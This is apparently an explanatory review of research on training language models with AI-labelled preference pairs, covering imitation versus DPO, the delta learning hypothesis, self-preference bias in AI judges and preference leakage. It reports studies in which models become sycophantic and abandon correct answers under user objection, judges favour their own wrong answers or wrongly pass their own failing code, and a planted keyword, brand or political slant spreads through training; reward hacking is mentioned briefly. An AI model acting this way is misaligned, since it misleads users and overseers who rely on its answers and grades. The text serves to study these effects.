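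For models first trained to imitate GPT-3.5, further training on preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than ten points, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. However, simply imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well for every pretrained model in the comparison, and so did imitating Claude. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeler, training on the labels added little or nothing to imitation. When Claude had both roles, Llama 7B did worse with the labels than with imitation alone.

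Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback mainly helps when the teacher is weaker than the labeler. This surprised them because the students given feedback had trained on the same preferences the evaluator applied, though an evaluator that favors text like its own would help the imitators. The result is less surprising given that a student imitating GPT-4 gets its answers word for word. A student that imitates GPT-3.5 and then gets GPT-4's feedback learns only GPT-4's preference between two answers that GPT-4 didn't write.

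But the gap between teacher and labeler can't be the full explanation, because a labeler the same size as the student still produced a clear gain in the summarization trial by Lee, Phatale and colleagues.

### Answers that nobody sampled

Llama 7B responded weakly to feedback, perhaps because its answers made poor training pairs or perhaps because the model was bad at learning from pairs. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the pairs between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the resulting win rates, which have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

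| Student | Llama 7B's pairs | Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the win rate by 2.6 points, which could be chance, while changing the student moved it by 23.5. The two sets of pairs may have been more alike than they seem, because under the usual recipe half of the answers in both would have come from the same teacher. Still, the result suggests that Llama 7B's pairs were not the main problem.

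The researchers also simulated a bandit, a much simpler problem in which a learner chooses among a fixed set of actions with different rewards. The 100 actions stood for possible answers. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of true reward and the student's around the 40th. One learner imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another got labels on 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, and these labels followed the true reward, so the labeler had no bias. The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels and calculated the ideal student for a penalty strength of 0.1. This student improved on its starting point, but its average reward was lower than the imitator's.

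Even an ideally trained student depends on the model it started from. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that the student would originally have written once in a billion attempts would still come up only about once in 45,000. Such an answer is also unlikely to appear in any labelled pair, so the reward model has no direct evidence that it should score higher. A weaker penalty would help in theory, but in practice the student would start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

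The bandit is a good model of the runs with GPT-3.5 as teacher, where none of the answers came from GPT-4. It doesn't explain the runs with GPT-4 as teacher, because GPT-4 wrote half of the answers in those pairs. GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answers most of the time. If so, its labels contained little information beyond which answer GPT-4 had written, and DPO was roughly another way of imitating GPT-4.

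Sharma and colleagues think AI feedback could still beat imitation if the pairs included enough excellent answers and the labels were reliable. They also warn against extending their result to human feedback, which has well-documented advantages over imitation. People who write example answers in bulk may lack the time or knowledge to make them detailed, but may still prefer detailed answers. Human comparisons can therefore reward qualities that human-written examples lack. A language model can easily write a detailed answer, and doing so can even cost less than labeling a pair, because labeling requires reading the prompt and both answers.

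### Pairs without a labeler

If a label mostly indicates which model wrote the better answer, researchers should be able to drop the labeler and always mark the stronger model's answer as preferred. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using models too weak to be worth imitating. They hypothesize that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even when neither is better than what the student already writes.

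The first demonstration of the effect used bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer, and training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the average hardly changed.

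Geng and colleagues based their main test on Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers had strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer 271,000 prompts, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and trained the same model, a version of Tülu 3 that had finished supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the most successful version of their test, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the winning answers and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the losing ones, without any judge reading the answers.

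| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same answers, labeled by GPT-4o | | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The student scored about six points higher than Qwen 2.5 3B, the model whose answers it had learned to prefer. It also matched the student trained on the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the winning answers in that data higher, at an average of 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B's. Another student, OLMo 2 7B, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the same pairing and to 54.8 with its own judge-labeled data.

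Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that scores rose with the gap in quality until it reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The researchers suspect this is because both answers were much better than the student's own, so making the rejected answer less likely also suppressed good behavior.

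These results don't fit easily with Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitation does at least as well as feedback. Training the Tülu student to prefer the 3B model's answers worked better than training it to imitate the 72B model's. One likely reason is that this student had already imitated strong answers during SFT, including some from GPT-4o, and had little to gain from more imitation. But Sharma and colleagues' students gained little from feedback after imitating GPT-4, so this explanation is incomplete. The later work also used a newer base model, many more prompts and different tests, any of which could matter.

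### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes using a list of weights. They measure a model by $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between its weights and the weights $\theta^*$ of a perfect classifier. A perfect model has $\alpha = 1$, and one that does no better than guessing has $\alpha = 0$. Two teachers with similarities $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$ classify each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's class.

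When the teachers choose the same class, the two parts of the update cancel. Only disagreements affect the student, and in a disagreement exactly one teacher is right. Suppose that the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 46% of inputs, and the better teacher will be right in 61% of those cases. Over many inputs, the student moves in the direction

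$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of this movement that points toward $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest comes from the teachers' errors and may do harm. Training can improve a student with similarity $\alpha_0$ if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's existing errors. With many weights, errors in random directions rarely line up, so $s$ is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would help once the model has more than 2,000 weights. The training must also stop in time, before the student fits the teachers' errors.

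The assumption of random errors is the weak point, because two language models from one family differ systematically. If the larger one tends to write longer answers or use more headings, that difference will push the student in the same direction across many pairs.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well such a feature predicts the label. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, then someone who sees only that feature can pick the winner with accuracy

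$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 70% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's contain bullet points, the accuracy is 70%, regardless of dataset size.

### Later tests

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that reason at length before answering. In *Decomposing the Delta*, they trained an 8B reasoning model on math problems. In one run, the winning and losing answers both came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and an automatic check had found the winners correct and the losers wrong. In another, every winning answer came from a weak 7B model and every losing answer from a 3B model, with no check for correctness. Imitating the 7B model's answers made the 8B model worse, but DPO on the unchecked pairs helped it about as much as DPO on the checked ones.

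Curci and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, with answers from many models ranked by an AI judge, and replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models all improved when trained on the original data, but when trained on data that preferred Qwen3 4B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's, half of them got worse and the rest stayed flat or gained much less.

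Students trained on the single pairs scored lower on benchmarks than students trained on the original data, but they became much better at ranking the winning answers above the losing ones. This would make sense if they were learning to recognize the larger model's style. The larger Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the longer answer in more than 80% of pairs, while in the original data the winner was longer in only 55%. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length gap, but on math problems a classifier given only the formatting could still separate winners from losers fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

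This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo 2 7B, a larger model from the same family. Curci and colleagues used different pairs of models and mostly smaller or older students, and they did not test whether removing the style differences would restore the gains. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a milder failure, in which training a stronger student to prefer a 7B search model's answers over those of its 3B counterpart lowered the student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

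Despite these problems, a major training recipe now includes size-based pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that these pairs complement pairs labeled by an AI judge. In the 32B reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME math competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9. The score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6, but later reinforcement learning raised it above 83.9.

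The recipe also made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected, a side effect that benchmark scores would not show. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the 7B Olmo 3 model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user object with lines such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. The DPO data contained 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B's answer was labelled as better than Qwen3 0.6B's, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training on the size-based pairs alone brought the rate to 35%, while training on the same answers with the labels reversed brought it down to 0.6%.

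Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the student evidently picked up this difference. Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 pairs of models and found that the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Yet the answer pairs contained no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the dataset had more than one turn, and the winning answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the losing ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious answer pairs didn't help either, so the signal was probably spread thinly over the whole dataset.

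These results all come from one kind of quiz, given to student models with seven or eight billion parameters. The quiz used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so a student that had become more willing to reconsider any answer would also count as more sycophantic. But no labeler chose the winners in the size-based pairs, so the change can't have come from a labeler's preference for agreement.

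### What a label adds to the pairing

GPT-4o relabeled Geng and colleagues' best dataset and agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Changing the other fifth of the labels moved the student's average score by only half a point, so GPT-4o's labels added almost nothing to general skill beyond the effect of the pairing. The two students clearly differed only on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares open-ended answers and a labeler's preferences would likely show. The other ten tests mostly have right answers or fixed requirements, so they are poorly suited to detecting those preferences.

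The size rule is only roughly accurate. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked it against reference answers but could rank only 18 to 24% of pairs. The rest could not be ranked, mostly because both answers were wrong. In the ranked pairs, the larger model's answer was better 84 to 89% of the time on search tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

Even a deliberately wrong label may do little damage. In another experiment, Lee, Zhou and colleagues took one model's answers to 3,500 math problems and trained four students, one for each combination of right and wrong answers as the preferred and rejected responses. All four scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, above the starting score of about 71.1%, including the student trained to prefer wrong answers over right ones. The researchers take this to mean that students learn more from the quality of the reasoning than from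 the final answer. That may be so, but better reasoning should usually go with right answers, so preferring wrong ones ought to have hurt. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on such text, regardless of the labels. The direction of the preference did matter in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers over a 3B model's, and fell to 63.2 with the labels reversed.

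Unlike the size rule, a judge can also pick the smaller model's answer when it is better, which weakens the link between the label and the larger model's habits. In the earlier example, bullet points appear in 70% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller one's. Under the size rule, an answer with bullet points wins 70% of the time. If a judge that ignores bullet points overturns 19.5% of the labels, the figure drops to 62%, so the labels still push the student towards bullet points, but less strongly.

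Drawing answers from many models should help more, because the preferred answers then don't all share one model's habits. Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. Three of four students improved more than they had with single pairs of models. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. All four stayed well below their results with the original judge-labeled data, whose answers came from roughly the same models. This gap is the experiments' closest measure of what the judge contributes when the answers are varied, and it looks substantial. The judge's contribution may come partly from choosing which answers to pair, since a judge can pick out an unusually good answer from any model.

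### A bias that travels with quality

Preference labels can also reinforce a habit that the labeler tends to choose against. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a student whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword and whose worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the student's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the winner contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the loser did. Training therefore rewarded the keyword along with the quality of the answers. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the keyword appeared in practically every answer, up from 19%.

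Using human labelers didn't prevent the bias. In a survey with the same procedure, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%. The effect depended on a link between the keyword and answer quality. Best-of-N selection raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers containing it were only slightly better, and didn't raise it when they were no better. Hahm and colleagues saw similar growth with brand promotion and political slants. They also used reward models built from the biased pairs to train two ordinary student models, whose own answers had no link between the keyword and quality. The keyword's frequency also rose in these students, though much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The methods they tried for suppressing the bias generally also made the answers improve less.

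The researchers created the link on purpose and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes does. Training on only the GPT-4.1-judged half of the Olmo 3 pairs also made the student more sycophantic, though by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. A likely reason is that larger models tend to write better answers and also give in to users more often, so a judge that picks the better answer will often pick the more sycophantic model's answer. But the official Tülu 3 model, which trained entirely on judge-labeled pairs, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

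## Tests of whether AI labelers favour their own writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It could affect labels when an AI labeler compares pairs that include its own answers, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Sharma, Keh and colleagues. If labelers have this tendency, a student could learn to write like its labeler even where that makes its answers no better.

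Studies agree that many judges often choose their own answers. They disagree about how much of this is bias, and about what causes it.

### Why a self-win rate is not enough

Suppose a judge compares its own answer to the question "What is 15% of 80?" with a rival's. The correct answer is 12. The judge picks its own answer in each of the following cases.

| Case | Judge's answer | Rival's answer | Would the judge also pick another model's version of its answer? |
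|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judgment | 12 | 15 | Yes |
| Favoritism | 15 | 12 | No |
| Shared mistake | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Familiar text | 12, in a layout the judge often uses | 12, in a layout it rarely uses | Yes, if the layout is familiar |

The self-win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, doesn't distinguish between sound judgments, favoritism, shared mistakes and a preference for familiar text. An answer key is enough to identify the sound judgments. To tell favoritism from a shared mistake, researchers also have to show the judge another model's wrong answer. A preference for familiar text is harder to isolate because the judge normally sees no author's name, so it can only favor its own answers by responding to something in their wording.

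### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that AI judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized 2,000 news articles. The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose almost linearly with self-recognition.

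As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other versions on unrelated tasks involving length, vowel count and readability. These versions fell on the same line, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning had not distorted the relationship. They might also have done so because both prompts present two summaries and ask for a choice. A model that has learned to choose the longer summary may do so in response to either prompt, and its two scores will then move together even if recognition has no effect.

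In another test, Panickssery and colleagues told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference. Naming the author can evidently sway some judges, but preference data doesn't normally include this information.

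Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, blame familiarity instead. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin flip. A model's own text tends to be more predictable to it than other text, so a judge that rates predictable text higher will usually rate its own text higher.

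One study first measured the bias by comparing eight AI judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

That number is hard to interpret because GPT-4 won 88% of these human votes. When a model is this far ahead, a large share of its losses may be voting mistakes, and a good judge should disagree with those. If 5% of voters picked the worse answer at random, a flawless judge would score 0.36 on this measure. If 10% did, it would score 0.78.

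The perplexity analysis covered six open models, because the researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, one of which had the strongest measured bias. Four of the six favored predictable text more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the predictable text itself. This supports the familiarity account, but one of the four, an early chat model called oasst-pythia-12b, also tended to underrate its own answers. Favoring predictable text therefore doesn't always produce self-preference. More recently, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference tracked self-recognition and answer length more closely than it tracked perplexity.

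### Judges against an answer key

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used math problems, factual questions and coding tasks so that they could check every answer. Eleven judge models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair presented in both orders.

When the strongest judges picked their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 97% of the cases where it picked its own. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on math problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. Weaker judges generally picked their own wrong answers at a lower rate, although they had many more of them.

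Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, seem to find the opposite, that larger models are less biased. On open-ended tasks, they used the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) in place of an answer key. This verdict matched human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference models give them. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14B version.

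The two results can both be true, because they measure different things. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let $\ell$ be the share of these in which it picks itself, and $w$ the share in which it picks itself although its answer is worse. The difference between the judge's win rate and the true one is then

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,w \;-\; a\,(1-\ell)$$

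The 86% for Qwen2.5 72B is a value of $w$, while *Beyond the Surface* reports the whole expression. A strong judge whose answers are better 90% of the time, and which picks its own answer in 98% of those cases and 80% of the rest, would have a bias of $0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.02$, or about 6 points. A tiny model whose answers are better only 10% of the time, and which chooses by flipping a coin, would have a bias of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 40 points, although it has no preference. The 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B look very much like this second case.

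### Hard questions

A judge that got a question wrong may simply be bad at judging answers to that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies and added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Wherever a judge's own answer had lost to a rival's, they looked for another model's answer that had also lost to the rival's, and asked the judge to compare those two. The difference between the judge's two votes is the part of the bias that depends on the answer being its own.

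The table gives a selection of the results. The second column of figures follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
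| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was indeed choosing almost at random. GPT-4 favored other models' losing summaries over its own on one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used to argue for self-recognition. Roytburg and colleagues report that the control removes 89.6% of the measured bias overall, and that about half of the earlier results remain statistically significant.

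The 89.6% figure understates the problem for some judges. It averages relative reductions across experiments, and the reduction exceeded 100% when a judge favored the other model's answer, as Llama 3.2 3B did on factual questions (167%). Several of the larger judges still gave their own wrong answers about 20 points more than other wrong answers. Some of these samples are very small, though, such as the 20 problems used for Qwen2.5 72B's math result. The control may also remove some real bias, since a losing answer from a model closely related to the judge would share much of the judge's style.

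The control matters less for training a student model than for studying bias. If a label ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the student learns the same error whether the labeler chose that answer because it wrote it or because it missed the mistake. The distinction does matter for predicting the student's style. Shared mistakes would make the student less accurate, while favouritism or a preference for familiar text would also make it write more like the labeler.

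Pombal and colleagues found the same difficulty with rubrics. They had 12 models judge whether code written by those same models would pass each of 5,685 software tests. On tests that the code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own code as for code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, so Qwen3 was slightly less likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code.

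GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests, so the ratio of 20 applies to only a small share of its verdicts. Its failures might also have been harder to spot than those of weaker models, so the researchers grouped the cases by how often all 12 judges had been right. In the three hardest groups, the ratio for GPT-5 was still between 7 and 15.

This control doesn't rule out shared mistakes. A model that submits a program has presumably missed any bugs in it, so its own code contains the kind of bug it is worst at noticing. Another model's code also contains bugs that the first model would catch. The ratio could be well above 1 for this reason alone.

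### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs in both orders, and a win counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

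LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs. In pairs by other models, it picked an answer designated in advance 43.4% of the time. The difference, 0.307, is its bias score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the twenty models significantly favored themselves and nine significantly favored others.

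Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score. The method does correct for position bias, and its baseline helps explain why some low scores mean little. Llama 3.2 3B has a bias of −0.001, but its baseline of 0.7% implies that it almost never picked the same answer in both orders.

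These studies suggest that a single self-preference figure for all AI judges would be meaningless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalued its own open-ended answers but was too lenient with its own code. Some strong judges clearly favor their own text beyond what general difficulty explains, others do the reverse, and the early results for weak judges were largely noise.

### From the judge to the student

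A reward model isn't told who wrote an answer, so if a labeler favours its own answers, the reward model can only learn to reward features that are common in the labeler's writing, and the student can only learn to produce those features. Favouritism can have an effect only if one answer in a pair comes from the labeler or closely resembles its writing.

GPT-4 could have favored its own writing when it labeled UltraFeedback, the dataset that produced the best student in the trials by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, because some of the answers it rated were its own. The summarization trial by Lee, Phatale and colleagues can't be used to test for this favoritism, because the labeler had not written any of the summaries it judged. A preference for familiar text is a broader problem, since it can affect any pair in which one answer is more predictable to the labeler than the other.

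Yang and colleagues measured biases large enough to matter in principle. Qwen3 235B had the smallest of the eight positive scores, 0.090. It picked its own answer in 50.4% of equal pairs, and its baseline implies that it chose consistently in about 83% of pairs by other models. If it was equally consistent when judging its own answers, it picked the rival's answer in about 33% of equal pairs. The ratio of 50.4 to 33 is close to the 60-to-40 tilt in the earlier bullet-point example. A tilt of that size could become a near-constant habit in an ideal student, but would have a much smaller effect in practice.

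Including only a few of the labeler's answers in the pool only partly limits how much the trained model picks up the labeler's style. In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair affects the estimated value of a feature only if its two answers differ in that feature, so adding pairs of other models' answers that don't differ in it leaves the estimate unchanged. In a short training run, though, fewer pairs that differ in the labeler's style also mean fewer updates toward that style.

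The effect would also be hard to see, because even fair labels will move the student toward GPT-4's style if GPT-4 is the best model in the pool. An answer that would win 80% of the time under fair labels would win 86% of the time if the labeler favored it enough to pick it 60% of the time over an equally good answer. A direct test would need a dataset that contains the labeler's answers, a second set of labels from an equally skilled but unrelated judge, and a student trained on each set. It would then check whether the student trained on the labeler's labels writes more like the labeler than the other student does.

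None of the self-preference studies described here trained students in this way. They measure judges, so any effect on a student is inferred from those measurements. Pombal and colleagues call reward modeling a natural next step. They expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a student learns to exploit flaws in its reward, and to make training stall or deteriorate sooner.

Self-rewarding training, which appeared in 2024, is an especially interesting case. A model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The updated model then repeats the process. Because the model wrote both answers in every pair, favoring its own work over a rival's can't decide the label. A preference for familiar text still can, and in theory it would compound. Suppose that the score includes a small bonus of $c \log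 \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for answers the model already finds likely. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the ideal student becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. If $c$ is half of $\beta$, the exponent is 1.5, and after three rounds it is $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. Two answers that started at 60% and 40% would end up at about 80% and 20%. This calculation again assumes an ideal student, and also that the model's preferences stay the same from round to round.

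### Remedies and their side effects

Leaving the labeler's own answers out of the pool prevents it from favoring them directly, but it can still favor text that is familiar to it or answers that share its mistakes. Most of the remedies researchers have measured change the labeler or the text it sees.

Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced its bias toward its own writing in some tests but not others. Chen and colleagues found that judges who reasoned first voted for their own wrong answers substantially less often, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues retested this with their control and found that reasoning helped some judges, while Qwen models tended to become more biased. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the bias slightly. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from greater reasoning effort on a test of following precise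 instructions.

Rewording the answers reduces the bias somewhat. *Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in the same attractive style, which lowered the bias of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 18.7 points to 7.2 and that of the 70B model from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous style lowered the bias of Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 points to 5.9. These reductions support the idea that surface style accounts for part of the preference. The method has a drawback for preference datasets, since rewriting can also remove differences in style that users care about.

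Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased models they tested. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three averaged at most about 19%.

In tests by Pombal and colleagues, AI judges favoured their own writing clearly less when they scored with rubrics than when they compared responses directly, but no less than when they gave a single overall score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Judges were more prone to this bias on rubric items about communication than on items about accuracy. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without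 eliminating it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering vectors could reduce a judge's bias toward its own writing. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The only judge tested was Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A vote for its own summary counted as unjustified if the majority verdict of three other models went against it. Three of the four vectors overturned 97% of these unjustified votes, while a prompt that warned the judge about the bias overturned none.

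The vectors also overturned many correct votes. The table compares the three strongest vectors with a version of the judge that the researchers fine-tuned with DPO.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself overturned | Justified votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
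| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |

Suppose a dataset contains 100 votes of each kind. Without intervention, the judge makes 100 errors. The optimized vector removes 97 of these but adds 97 new ones, so the total doesn't change. The two averaged vectors raise the total to 113 and 116, while DPO lowers it to 70. The averaged vectors seem mostly to make the judge vote against its own summaries, whether good or bad. DPO has a less dramatic effect, but it would be the better choice for labeling a dataset with this mix of votes.

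## Measurements of favouritism between related generators and judges

A student model trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers will write somewhat like GPT-4o. If GPT-4o later grades that student, a preference for text like its own can raise the grade, even though GPT-4o wrote none of the answers it is comparing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a student higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would, because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

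The teacher, also called the data generator, and the judge can be related in three ways. They can be the same model. One can be derived from the other, if developers trained it further from the other's weights or trained it on the other's answers. Or they can belong to the same family, such as the GPT models, and share a design and much of their training data.

### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. They used the pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then each judged every pair of copies of the same model on open-ended questions from Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

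Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini both judge comparisons between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's. GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. That student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is a fifth higher than that. The same holds for Gemini's student, so the leakage score, which averages the two relative increases, is 20%.

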